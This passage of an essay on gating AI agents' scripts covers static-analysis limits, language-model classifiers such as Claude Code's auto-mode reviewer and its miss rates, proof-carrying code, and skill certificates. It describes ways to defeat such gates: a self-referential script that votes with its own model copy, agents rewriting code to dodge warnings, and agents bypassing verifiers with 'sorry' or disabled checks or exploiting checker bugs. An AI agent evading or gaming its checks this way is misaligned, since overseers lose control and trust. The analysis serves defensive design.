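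The researchers also tried a rule that changed "unreachable" to "unknown" when a function's name or surroundings suggested a gap in the graph. It corrected 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts in asciinema and 15 of the 19 in Sublist3r. It corrected neither of the two about network requests, because the missing calls were too far from the functions they led to.

JavaScript has similar problems. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski cite a false-negative rate of 47.6% for SōjiTantei, a 2022 tool that checks whether JavaScript packages can reach vulnerable functions. They add that an analyzer may miss an entire module if the program computes the module's name as it runs.

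Precision figures also need care, because they depend on the ratio of false to real calls in the test. *Call Me Maybe* (2025), which uses machine learning to improve JavaScript call graphs, points out that false candidate calls far outnumber real ones. Suppose a tool finds every real call and also accepts 1% of the false ones. Its precision is 99% in a test with 100 of each, but 50% in a test with 100 real calls and 10,000 false ones.

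Low precision may still be acceptable in a gate. *Artemis* (2025) describes a tool for PHP, a language for websites, that looks for requests whose destination an outsider can control. The tool includes as many hidden calls as it can, which gives its call graphs a recall of 98.3% to 100% but the lowest precision of the tools compared. The hidden calls added no false alarms about requests, because later steps of the analysis filtered them out. Some simpler tools that match calls to functions by name alone had recall as low as 5.4%.

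A gate could also refuse a script whenever its analyzer encounters a feature it can't handle. Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026), in *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph*, built a system that adds warnings about such features to Java analyzers. In one example, a program stores a class's name as fixed text in a variable and loads the class by that name on the next line. The analyzer OPAL handles only a name written directly in the call, so it misses what happens next and doesn't report a problem.

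The warnings flagged 74% to 92% of the missed calls in programs new to the system. A coding agent then tried to rewrite programs to avoid the features that triggered the warnings, and succeeded in 30 of 47 cases without changing what the programs did. So an agent may often be able to rewrite a script to avoid the features that trigger such a warning.

### A host name is not a machine

Even a correct host name doesn't determine which machine receives the data. Before connecting, the computer looks up the name to get a numerical address. The domain's owner can change this address at any time, large sites give different addresses to users in different places, and settings on the user's computer can override the lookup. This usually doesn't matter, because a reviewer cares who runs the server rather than which machine it is. With an encrypted connection, the server has to present a certificate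 for the name, so a false address normally causes an error.

Redirects are a bigger problem because a server can answer a request with another address, and many libraries follow it automatically. A script that contains only `logs.example.com` may therefore contact a second host that the server specifies. If the server uses code 307 or 308, a client that follows the redirect sends the same data again, so the second host may receive the whole archive. Python's `requests` library follows redirects unless the script sets `allow_redirects=False`, whereas `curl` follows them only with the option `-L`. A gate can check for these settings and refuse scripts that allow redirects.

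Traffic may also go through a proxy. Environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY` can configure a script's libraries to use one. A proxy normally can't read encrypted data that passes through it, but Rapoport and colleagues set one in a virtual phone's network settings and made the phone trust the proxy's certificate. The proxy could then read the apps' encrypted web requests without any change to the apps. A gate can fix proxy settings before the run, along with the other inputs.

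### Which data does the script send?

Knowing that line 3 can contact only `logs.example.com` doesn't tell the reviewer what the archive contains. With all the inputs fixed, a gate may be able to compute the exact upload and search it for a known password. But a script can reveal a secret without sending a copy of it:

```python
if key[0] == "a":
    ping("a.example.com")
else:
    ping("b.example.com")
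```

Both hosts may be on the permitted list, and neither receives any part of the key. But anyone who sees which host the script contacts learns whether the key begins with an "a". Detecting this leak requires comparing what the script does with different keys, and Pérez-Acle proved that neither compliance nor violation can be confirmed for rules that depend on such comparisons.

Many tools use *taint analysis* instead. They mark data from a sensitive source and every value the script computes from it, then warn if a marked value reaches an upload. A tool that follows only values would miss the leak in the example, because no part of the key reaches `ping`. The tool could also mark everything that depends on a branch involving the key, but that would cause more false alarms.

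Gaps in the call graph can also cause errors in taint analysis. Rafieian and colleagues point out that a missing call can hide a leak, but it can also cause a false alarm by hiding a check that makes the data safe to send.

A cruder method is to check what the script may read. If the log script can read only `config.json` and the files in `logs/`, and nothing else gives it the user's login key, it can't send the key anywhere, whatever else it does. The reviewer then only has to decide whether the logs are safe to upload.

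## Can a language model judge scripts that a static analyzer cannot?

Whether the logs are safe to upload depends on what they contain, who runs `logs.example.com` and what the user asked for. A static analyzer can't take these into account, but a language model can read the script, the logs and the user's request together and give a verdict. A model will also answer questions that analyzers can only approximate, such as whether a script always stops.

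### A model is a procedure

When a model judges a script, a computer turns the text into numbers, combines them with the model's fixed weights, and picks a token, which is a word or part of one. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete or reaches a length limit. All of this is ordinary arithmetic, and the limit guarantees that it ends. A model used in this way is therefore a static analyzer, with the same limits as any other. This script exploits them:

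```python
import os
if model_approves(own_text()):
    os.remove("notes.txt")
```

Here `model_approves` contains the whole model. If it always picks the most likely token, it gives the same verdict on the script every time. An approval is then wrong because the script deletes the file, and a rejection is a false alarm.

Computers usually pick tokens at random using the model's probabilities, so the gate and the script's copy of the model may reach different verdicts. If the model approves this script half the time, then in a quarter of cases the gate approves it and the script deletes the file.

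A more effective script consults its copy a thousand times and deletes the file if most of the verdicts are approvals. If the model approves this script 90% of the time, the gate usually lets it through, and it almost certainly deletes the file. If the model approves it only 10% of the time, the script almost never deletes anything, but the gate usually rejects it. Having the gate take a vote among many answers doesn't help, because the script can contain the same vote.

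An agent is unlikely to submit such a script. The script would have to include the model's weights, which can take up hundreds of gigabytes, or contact the model over the network, which a gate can block. A model may well also be right about scripts that a particular analyzer misjudges, since the two can fail on different scripts.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

A model can avoid some mistakes by declining to answer. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, study AI systems that may answer "don't know". They call a system *accurate* if it has no chance of giving a wrong answer, even if its answers are random. People *trust* the system if they assume it is accurate. The system is *human-level* if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

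They prove that a system that is accurate and trusted can't be human-level. One version of the proof is about whether programs stop on every input. It uses a program that takes two inputs, the text of a program P and a record T of a run of the AI system, and does the following:

1. If T is not a genuine record of the system judging P, stop.
2. If the verdict in T is anything other than "P always stops", stop.
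3. Otherwise, run P on the inputs P and T, and return something different from what P returns.

If the system is accurate, the program reaches step 3 only when P always stops, so the program always stops. But the system can never report that it does. Suppose some run did, and let T be the record of that run. Given its own text and T as inputs, the program would reach step 3, run itself on those inputs and return something different from what it returns on them, which is impossible. T can be the record of any possible run, however improbable, so the proof covers systems that answer at random.

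People who trust the system assume it is accurate, and from that assumption they can prove in a few lines that the program always stops. The system cannot reach the same verdict, so it isn't human-level.

This definition of "human-level" is very demanding, because a system that fails on a single odd program doesn't meet it. The people in the proof have an advantage because they assume the system is accurate, which takes no special insight, and someone who doubts its accuracy can't use the proof. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that people reason better than AI in general, and they note that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Training the system to handle the odd program wouldn't get around the theorem, because the retrained system would fail on a different one.

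They prove similar results for other properties, including whether a program ever enters a "harmful" state, provided that the system always stops and doesn't enter such a state itself. They also relax the accuracy requirement for programs that make random choices. A *calibrated* system answers "halts" with a probability within 25 percentage points of the program's real chance of halting, unless it always declines to answer. For any calibrated system that always stops, there is a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 99%, but the system never gives an answer about it.

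These results matter little in practice for a gate. A sound analyzer has to reject some scripts that its users could prove harmless, but the scripts in these proofs do nothing useful. The theorem also doesn't apply to a reviewer that sometimes gives wrong answers, as current models do, so we can't use it to work out how often they are wrong.

### Tests on 2,328 C programs

In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 2,328 C programs from the 2025 International Competition on Software Verification. The models had to determine whether each program stops on every possible input. About two thirds of the programs do. The log script doesn't, because the server may never return 200.

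The researchers used the competition's scoring, which penalizes wrong answers heavily:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct that the program always stops | +2 |
| Correct that it may run forever, with a valid witness | +1 |
| Correct that it may run forever, without a valid witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrong that it may run forever | −16 |
| Wrong that it always stops | −32 |

A *witness* here is a description of an endless run that a separate tool can check. With these penalties, answering "always stops" is worthwhile only if it is more than 94% likely to be right.

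The researchers collected 20 answers from each model for each program. They scored single answers and also votes among ten answers. The verdict of a vote was "unknown" unless all the answers other than "unknown" agreed.

| Model | Score with one answer | Score with a vote of ten | No unanimous verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 8% |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 22% |
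| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 30% |

The highest possible score was 4,079. Among the competition's specialized tools, PROTON scored 3,685, UAutomizer 3,334 and AProVE 2,219. With voting, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second and third, behind PROTON. With single answers, both would also have been behind UAutomizer. The comparison does not account for computing resources, since the tools ran on ordinary processors for up to 15 minutes per program. All five models are from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably score higher.

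Voting helped the weaker models most. It removes mistakes that a model makes only some of the time, such as getting a variable's value wrong in one attempt out of five. But if a model makes the same mistake about a program every time, all ten answers agree and the vote is wrong. A gate could use the same rule, approving a script only if all ten answers are approvals and sending all other scripts to a person.

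The models were much worse at giving evidence. The checking tool accepted witnesses for only 41.4% of GPT-5's correct "may run forever" verdicts and 40.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Most of the rejected witnesses were well formed but didn't describe a real endless run of the program. The competition uses several checking tools and accepts a witness if any of them does, so these percentages may be somewhat too low.

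Models did better when they could state a condition on the inputs instead. For example, if a program keeps adding 2 to *x* while *x* is even, it runs forever exactly when *x* starts even. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the condition for running forever exactly right 87% of the time, compared with 80% for the competition's format. On another 40 programs whose conditions involved products or squares, it got 77% right.

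The models didn't have to give any evidence when they judged that a program always stops. Evidence would matter most for that verdict, because a gate would use it to let a script through.

Scores fell as programs got longer. The programs that GPT-5 correctly classified as always stopping averaged about 4,400 tokens, while the ones it wrongly classified as always stopping averaged about 13,500. Longer programs also tend to be more complicated in other ways, so length may not be the cause. GPT-5 made almost no mistakes on simple programs with loops, arrays or recursion, but failed on 15% of a group of multi-threaded programs, which do several things at once.

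The programs are public, so some of them may have been in the models' training data. Sultan and colleagues think it unlikely that memorization explains the results, partly because renaming functions and variables made no difference on a related benchmark. They left tests with deliberately misleading rewrites to future work. Such tests matter for a gate because an attacker can choose how to write a script. Comments have no effect on most analyzers, but a false comment may change a model's answer.

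### The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives approval fatigue as a reason for building it. The alternatives were a sandbox, which needs configuration for each new capability, and an option to skip all permission prompts.

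Many users had already weakened manual approval. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written allow-rules for shell commands by June 2026. Many of these rules covered a whole interpreter, such as `python:*`, which lets any Python script run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. Users looked more carefully at plans than at individual permission prompts, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presented.

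The classifier works in two stages, according to besthub.dev's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?*. A fast first stage produces a single token and tends to block too much. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the action before deciding whether to block it. Users can specify which domains, code repositories and storage they consider internal (gu-log, 2026). The default rules cover actions such as destroying data, sending it out and weakening security. A static analyzer could also check a list of approved domains, but it would have trouble applying a general rule against weakening security.

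Anthropic's tests gave these error rates:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut the number of wrongly blocked calls from about 850 to 40, but it also let more harmful actions through, because it reviews only what the first stage flagged. It can release a flagged action but can't catch one that the first stage missed. The 17% comes from only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

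besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with a very different result. Across 128 scenarios, auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 it should have allowed (20%). Users can't predict the miss rate in their own work from either test, because each rate depends heavily on which actions the testers chose.

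The classifier is neither sound nor complete, since it both misses harmful actions and blocks harmless ones. According to besthub.dev, Anthropic doesn't intend auto mode for situations that require zero risk. Auto mode is still an improvement over allowing every Python script, but a user who reads each command carefully may be giving up some protection for speed by switching to it.

### A script that depended on the Riemann hypothesis

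Some scripts are hard for a reviewer because the answer depends on mathematics that nobody has worked out yet. Until November 2026, this was true of a script that searches for an exception to the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is about the complex numbers at which a certain function equals zero, but Lagarias (2001), in *An Elementary Problem Equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis*, proved that it is equivalent to a statement about whole numbers. Let σ(*n*) be the sum of all the divisors of *n*, and let *H*ₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. The Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if, for every whole number *n* from 1 up,

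σ(*n*) ≤ *H*ₙ + exp(*H*ₙ) · log(*H*ₙ).

For *n* = 12, the divisors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, which add up to 28, and the right side is about 28.32. The two sides are equal for *n* = 1, so a script can start its search at 2:

```python
import os
k = 2
while not any(exceeds(n, k) for n in range(2, k + 1)):
    k = k + 1
os.remove("notes.txt")
```

The function `exceeds(n, k)` calculates the right side to *k* decimal places and returns True only if σ(*n*) exceeds it by more than the largest possible rounding error. Each round checks one more number and rechecks the earlier ones with an extra digit, so the search never gets stuck on a close case. The script therefore deletes `notes.txt` if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false.

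A test run would reveal little because, as Lagarias notes, any exception would have to be very large. The search could skip most numbers, because MacArevey (2026) shows in *On the Lagarias Inequality and Superabundant Numbers* that the smallest exception would have to be *superabundant*, meaning that σ(*n*)/*n* is larger than for any smaller number, as it is for 12.

An ordinary static analyzer rejects this script, just as it rejects the Goldbach script. A model that recognizes Lagarias's inequality can now conclude that the script will never delete the file, though it will keep the processor busy until someone stops it. Before the proof, the right answer was "don't know".

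On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof, which he found with Claude, as a Lean library of about 17 million lines. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), posted on a blog about Lean earlier that month, explains that AI-generated Lean code is good evidence for a theorem only after further tests. The code might, for example, prove a slightly different statement or exploit a bug in the checker.

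The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) The communities confirmed four things:

1. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is correct.
2. Alpöge's library compiles without errors, as dozens of people found.
3. The library proves exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
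4. Several independent checkers accept the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker went through the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes. People take much longer to understand the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a 265-page guide that was still a working draft with thirteen unproved hypotheses on 22 November, although the Lean proof has no such gaps. So a reviewer can know the script is harmless without understanding why the Riemann hypothesis is true.

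The reviewer still has to check that the script tests Lagarias's inequality correctly. Suppose the agent had written a simpler version that adds up *H*ₙ with Python's floating-point numbers, which have about 16 significant digits. The sum would stop growing after *n* = 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion, because 1/*n* would be too small to change it. The divisor sums would keep growing, so the script would eventually find a false exception and delete `notes.txt`. A model that recognized the inequality and relied on the proof would wrongly approve this version.

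### Why the proof leaves undecidability untouched

Undecidability applies only to classes of scripts, so the theorems do not rule out a proof about the Goldbach script, but that script still needs its own proof.

The new proof settles infinitely many scripts, because the same search can be written in endless ways. But no procedure can correctly answer, for every script, whether a proof of its harmlessness exists. If one could, a script could run that procedure on its own text, delete `notes.txt` if the answer was yes, and otherwise stop. If the answer was yes, the script would delete the file despite having a proof of harmlessness, which is impossible if the proof system is reliable. If the answer was no, the script would stop without deleting anything, and a step-by-step record of its run would prove it harmless, so the answer should have been yes.

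A proof that a script is harmless can be checked, however. A program that generated every possible Lean proof in order of length and checked each one would eventually have reached a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though not within any realistic time. Claude and Alpöge found one much sooner by not searching blindly. Better models can shorten the search for other scripts too, but the search never ends if a script is harmless and no proof of its harmlessness exists.

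## Does it help to make the agent prove its own script safe?

The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis was very hard to find, but a computer can check it in under half an hour. A gate can use this difference by making the agent submit, with each script, a proof that the script is safe. Such a proof is a *certificate*, which is finite evidence that a script has a property and can be verified in finite time. The gate checks the certificate instead of working out for itself whether the script is safe, and refuses any script without a valid one.

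### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed this method for operating-system kernels that run code from programs they don't trust. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, set out more of the theory. For an agent's script, it would work like this:

1. The gate's designer publishes a policy. It lists the operations a script may perform and the conditions for each, what the script may take for granted when it starts, and the rules of inference a proof may use.
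2. The agent writes a script and gives an *invariant* for each loop, a statement that is true at the start of every pass.
3. A program computes the script's *verification condition*. If this mathematical statement is true, every operation in the script meets the policy's conditions.
4. The agent proves the verification condition and submits the script, the invariants and the proof.
5. The gate computes the verification condition again from the submitted script. It then checks that every step of the proof follows by a permitted rule and that the proof ends with this condition.
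6. If the proof is valid, the script runs without further checks. Otherwise, the gate refuses it.

Because the gate computes the condition itself, the agent can't get a script through by proving something easier. If someone changes the script afterwards, the proof usually becomes invalid. If the proof is still valid, the changed script is safe too.

Checking a proof always finishes, because a proof has finitely many steps. The agent has to find the proof, and that search may never end. An agent that submits the Goldbach script today can't supply a proof, so the gate refuses the script, as a sound analyzer would. If someone later proves the conjecture, the agent can attach the proof and the gate can accept the script without an upgrade, as long as the gate's rules of inference are strong enough.

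The gate relies on very little trusted code. Necula reports that a simple version of his proof checker is only a couple of pages long, although the program that computes the verification condition must also be correct. The eBPF verifier, by contrast, does the whole analysis inside the kernel.

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that pick out the network packets an application wants. They wrote the filters in assembly language and generated the proofs automatically. The kernel had to check each filter's proof only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. According to Necula, the filters ran ten times faster than equivalent ones in BPF, the interpreted language that inspired eBPF. But none of the filters contained loops, which are what make proofs difficult.

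### A proof about a loop

Suppose the agent replaces line 2 of the log script with a loop that writes a separate file for each log:

```python
target = "archive/x"
for log in logs:
    write(target, compress(log))
    target = target + "x"
```

The first log goes to `archive/x`, the second to `archive/xx`, and so on. The policy allows writes only to paths that consist of `archive/` followed by one or more letters. A proof can cover every possible number of logs, whereas a test can cover only some.

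Let *I*(*t*) mean that the string *t* consists of `archive/` followed by one or more letters. The agent's invariant is that *I*(`target`) holds at the start of every pass. The verification condition then has three parts:

1. *I*(`archive/x`) holds.
2. For every string *t*, if *I*(*t*) holds, then the policy allows a write to *t*.
3. For every string *t*, if *I*(*t*) holds, then *I*(*t* + `x`) holds.

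The program that computes the condition works backwards through the loop. The invariant must hold again after the last line, when `target` has one more `x`, which gives part 3. The write gives part 2, and the line before the loop gives part 1.

All three parts are easy to prove. Part 1 is true because `x` is a letter. Part 2 is true because *I*(*t*) is exactly what the policy requires. Part 3 is true because adding a letter to one or more letters gives one or more letters. By induction, every write in every pass goes to a permitted path.

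The agent has to choose the invariant carefully. "`target` starts with `archive/`" satisfies parts 1 and 3 but not part 2, because `archive/../notes.txt` also starts with `archive/` but leads outside that directory. "`target` is `archive/x`" satisfies parts 1 and 2 but not part 3, because it is false from the second pass on. Necula considers finding good invariants the main difficulty in general. No procedure can find a suitable invariant and proof for every safe script, because such a procedure could confirm that any safe script is safe, which is impossible.

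### A safe script without a proof

A gate that demands proofs still refuses some safe scripts. Pérez-Acle's script that searches for evidence of its own safety works here too:

```python
import os
for text in all_texts():
    if valid_proof(own_text(), text):
        os.remove("notes.txt")
        break
```

Here `all_texts()` produces every finite text, shortest first, and `valid_proof` is the gate's own checker for the rule "never touch `notes.txt`". As before, if the checker accepted a proof, the script would delete the file, so a sound checker never accepts one. The script therefore searches forever and does no harm, but the gate always refuses it.

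Pérez-Acle proves that for every sound checker of *n* bits, there is a safe script of about *n* bits that it never passes. The script consists of the checker's code and a short wrapper, whose length doesn't depend on the checker. The shortest such script may be much smaller. For example, if the ZF axioms are consistent, a gate that accepts only proofs from them never passes the safe script that searches for a contradiction in ZF, and the instructions for that search take about two kilobytes.

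The argument that the script is harmless assumes that the checker is sound. If the gate's designer added this assumption as an axiom, the enlarged checker could pass the script, but there would be a new script it couldn't pass. Pérez-Acle shows that even infinitely many extra axioms don't help if a program can list them.

He extends the result to secrecy with a script that searches for a proof that it keeps a bit secret and publishes the bit if it finds one. For the requirement to answer every input, he describes a script that searches for a proof that it meets the requirement, loops forever if it finds one, and returns 0 otherwise. As he words it, this script would never return 0, because an unsuccessful search never ends. The argument works if the script checks only the first *n* texts on input *n*.

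None of these scripts does anything useful, so refusing them costs little. It matters more whether agents can write proofs for ordinary code.

### How well do models write proofs?

Most tests use Dafny, Verus or Lean. Dafny is a programming language with built-in verification, and Verus verifies programs written in Rust. In both, the author writes specifications and hints, such as invariants, and an automatic solver tries to complete the proof. In Lean, the author usually writes the proof in more detail, and a small kernel checks it.

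*P³* (2026) sorts benchmarks by what the model has to write: only the proof, the code and the proof, or the specification as well. DafnyBench belongs to the first group. Its 782 programs lack some of the hints the solver needs, and the model has to restore them. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave models formal specifications and asked for both code and proof. They collected 12,504 specifications and used the 10,868 that passed their quality checks. Models had five attempts on most tasks and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure.

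VeriContest (May 2026) is a set of programming-competition problems in Rust. In its proof task, the model gets the specification and the code and has one attempt at a proof in Verus. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the problems into Lean and let agents submit up to 40 versions of each proof. They also ran the Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, allowing up to ten attempts.

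| Test | What the model wrote | Success |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, original study | hints for the proof | 68% (best model) |
| DafnyBench, 2025 rerun | hints for the proof | 89% (best model) |
| Bursuc and colleagues, Dafny | code and proof | 82% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, Verus | code and proof | 44% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, Lean | code and proof | 27% |
| VeriContest, GPT-5.5, one attempt | proof in Verus | 14% |
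| Serbanuta and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 | proof in Lean | 100% of 1,325 theorems |
| Serbanuta and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 | proof in Verus, 50 problems | 98% (36% at first attempt) |

Bursuc and colleagues report that success on DafnyBench rose from 68% to 96% in a year. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the 96% counts every program that at least one tested model solved, so 89% is the fairer comparison.

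The jump from 14% to 100% also overstates progress between models, because the agents could retry and had tools and worked examples. The result is still impressive. A proof took a median of 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and 71% of the proofs passed their first official check. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, proved all 50 theorems that had taken Opus 5.5 the longest, even at its lowest effort setting.

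Serbanuta and colleagues built the verifier they tested, and they don't yet know how well the results apply to their customers' code, where someone has to do the harder work of writing the specifications from scratch. GPT-5.5 got 48% of the VeriContest specifications right from the problem descriptions, and produced a correct specification, program and proof together for only 5% of the problems. In *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026), most of the seven open-weight models tested on 11 problems produced no verified Dafny programs from a bare description, though Gemma 4-31B reached 55%.

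*AutoSpec* (2026) points out that benchmarks don't systematically test agents on real-world code that has been automatically translated for verification. Most of the tasks are functions that compute a result, so they don't show how well models would prove properties of scripts that delete and upload files. "Writes only inside `archive/`" is usually easier to prove than full correctness, but a proof about a shell script needs a formal description of every command the script uses.

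### Rewriting until the gate says yes

A human programmer may spend an afternoon reworking safe code that a verifier has rejected, as when Cilium's developers rework code for the eBPF verifier. An agent can submit another version within minutes, so a check on agents' code can be stricter than one on people's code and reject unfamiliar constructions that are probably harmless.

The agent can also change the script to make the proof easier. Necula gives the example of adding a bounds check before a program accesses an array. Similarly, before each write, an agent can add a test that stops the script if the path isn't permitted. Part 2 of the verification condition is then trivial to prove, whatever the loop does to `target`. An agent can make any script comply with a rule about write paths this way, but the script may then stop partway through its work, as it might under a monitor.

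A proof that costs a dollar and takes three minutes is expensive and slow for a script that runs once and takes two seconds. Simple scripts should need much simpler proofs than competition problems, and for many scripts a list of permitted paths is enough.

The argument against relying on rewriting is that repeated attempts make it more likely that the agent will exploit a flaw in the checker or the policy. If the checker is sound and the policy is right, the number of attempts doesn't matter, because a false statement has no valid proof. But if the checker has a bug, an agent that revises its proof after every error message may arrive at an invalid proof that the checker accepts. This can happen without any intent to do harm, as long as the agent keeps whatever passes.

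In practice, an agent may try to bypass the verifier instead of proving its script safe. In Lean, the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and Dafny has attributes that switch off verification. Bursuc and colleagues had to check for such bypasses, including cheating strategies they noticed in their own experiments. Serbanuta and colleagues let agents change only the proof, and required the theorem and the code around it to stay identical to the original, byte for byte. They allowed no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, and they rechecked the accepted proofs from their main run in a clean copy.

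A gate needs the same separation. If the agent can edit the policy, or how the invariants define terms such as "permitted path", it can make a false claim true by changing what the claim means.

### A correct proof of the wrong thing

The proof about `archive/` is valid, but if the script runs again tomorrow, its first write replaces today's `archive/x`. The policy restricts where the script may write but doesn't require it to keep old archives, which the user probably also wanted.

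*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) shows that a program can be "verified" without any check that it computes the right result. The researchers reproduced an earlier system that uses Dafny to generate Python code, this time with Claude Opus 4.7, and ran it on HumanEval, a set of small programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, which is a statement of what must be true when the program finishes. Dafny still checked other properties of these programs, such as whether they terminate. The system's example prompt had no postcondition either, so the finding reflects that setup more than what the model can do.

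Vempaty and colleagues' own system required every proof to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11%) failed hidden tests in one benchmark, and 229 of 1,545 (15%) failed in another. Faulty translation or faulty tests could explain some of these failures, but a weak specification can easily cause them. In one of their examples, the program is supposed to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result not be negative, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies it.

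One remedy is to test the specification itself by checking that it accepts correct results and rejects wrong ones. VeriContest includes such a check. Vempaty and colleagues' system produced 1,316 programs on this benchmark that were fully verified and passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them (41%) also passed this check and the benchmark's other checks.

A prohibition such as "never write outside `archive/`" has the advantage that a person can write it once, review it carefully and use it for thousands of scripts. What the user wants from a script changes with every task, so someone has to write a new specification each time. If the agent writes it, a valid proof shows only that the script does what the agent thought the user meant.

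### What a proof assumes about the machine

A proof is about a mathematical model of a computer. Necula and Lee modelled the Alpha, the processor they used, as an abstract machine that checks every memory access and stops if the policy forbids the access. The real processor doesn't make these checks, but the proof shows that they would always pass, so the program can run safely without them.

The model leaves out caches, timing and interrupts, which don't matter for this policy. It does include the processor's 64-bit arithmetic. For ordinary whole numbers, *x* + 8 is always larger than *x*, but on the Alpha the sum starts again from 0 when it reaches 2⁶⁴. A model that used ordinary arithmetic could therefore allow a safety proof for a program that accesses the wrong part of memory.

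The guarantee also depends on the kernel meeting the conditions that the proof assumes. In one of Necula and Lee's examples, the kernel must put the address of a particular table entry in a register before the program starts. If it puts another address there, the proof guarantees nothing.

The proof about the log files similarly assumes that `write` changes only the file at the given path. If `archive/x` is a symbolic link to `notes.txt`, the script overwrites the user's notes even though the proof is valid, so the gate still has to check for links or use a sandbox.

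The translation from a programming language into a prover's language can introduce errors too. Serbanuta and colleagues tested theirs by running 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and each gave the same output as the original Rust program. These results are good evidence, but they don't prove that the translation is always right.

### Certificates for agent skills

In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, Alfredo Metere proposes certificates for agent skills. Each skill declares its capabilities, such as reading files or contacting hosts. A skill earns a certificate by passing three checks:

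1. A static analyzer over-approximates the effects of the skill's scripts and compares them with the declared capabilities.
2. The component that carries out tool calls accepts only calls that use a declared capability.
3. *Bounded model checking* searches all sequences of tool calls up to a certain length for one in which something changes without a matching entry in the log.

The second check is the most convincing because a tool call is finite data, so the component can always compare it with a list. However, the check doesn't cover what a script does after a permitted call has started it.

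Metere writes that for mainstream scripting languages, a script's set of possible effects is "finite, computable, and already produced by existing dataflow analyzers". This is wrong for the exact set, because a procedure that computed it for every script would show which scripts touch `notes.txt` and so solve the halting problem. The set needn't be finite either, since a script that reads a host's name from a data file may contact any host. An analyzer can compute an over-approximation for every script, and Metere's method uses one. If everything in the over-approximation is permitted, so is everything in the exact set, so his argument for the first check still holds.

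The mistake matters more for how he states the goal, which is to produce for each skill either a certificate or an example of a session that exceeds the declared capabilities. No procedure can always do this, because it would decide whether an arbitrary script stays within its declared capabilities, which is undecidable. A sound analyzer will sometimes reject a harmless skill, for which no real example of a violation exists.

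The published software is also weaker than the theory, because its analyzer searches the text of scripts for patterns. It treats known ways of running generated code, such as `eval`, as if they could have any effect, but that caution doesn't make the search sound. The expression `getattr(os, "rem" + "ove")` evaluates to Python's function for deleting files without containing the name `remove`, so the analyzer misses the deletion unless one of its patterns covers `getattr`. Metere suggests Semgrep or CodeQL as stronger replacements, but both missed many vulnerable samples in Firouzi and Ghafari's tests.

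For the third check, the software tries all sequences one by one. With *d* declared capabilities and sequences of *K* calls, there are (*d* + 1)^*K* cases. Metere considers this practical for up to ten capabilities and eight calls, or about 214 million cases. But he says a typical sequence has about 100 calls, which makes 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ cases with three capabilities. A solver that checks many sequences at once might handle that many, and his worked example uses such a solver.

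Metere compares his certificates to proof-carrying code, but when an agent loads a skill, the software repeats all three checks instead of verifying a short proof. Repeating them prevents a dishonest author from faking the results, but the user has to trust the entire analyzer. Necula's method, by contrast, moves the difficult analysis out of the part the user has to trust.

In the worked example, a skill that summarizes web pages declares two capabilities, and the analyzer rejects it because its script also writes to a cache folder. The operator adds this write to the declared list, and the skill passes. That is reasonable for a cache, and the check found a write that a reader could have missed. But the operator got the skill to pass by loosening the policy, and from then on the agent can use the skill's declared capabilities for irreversible actions without asking anyone.
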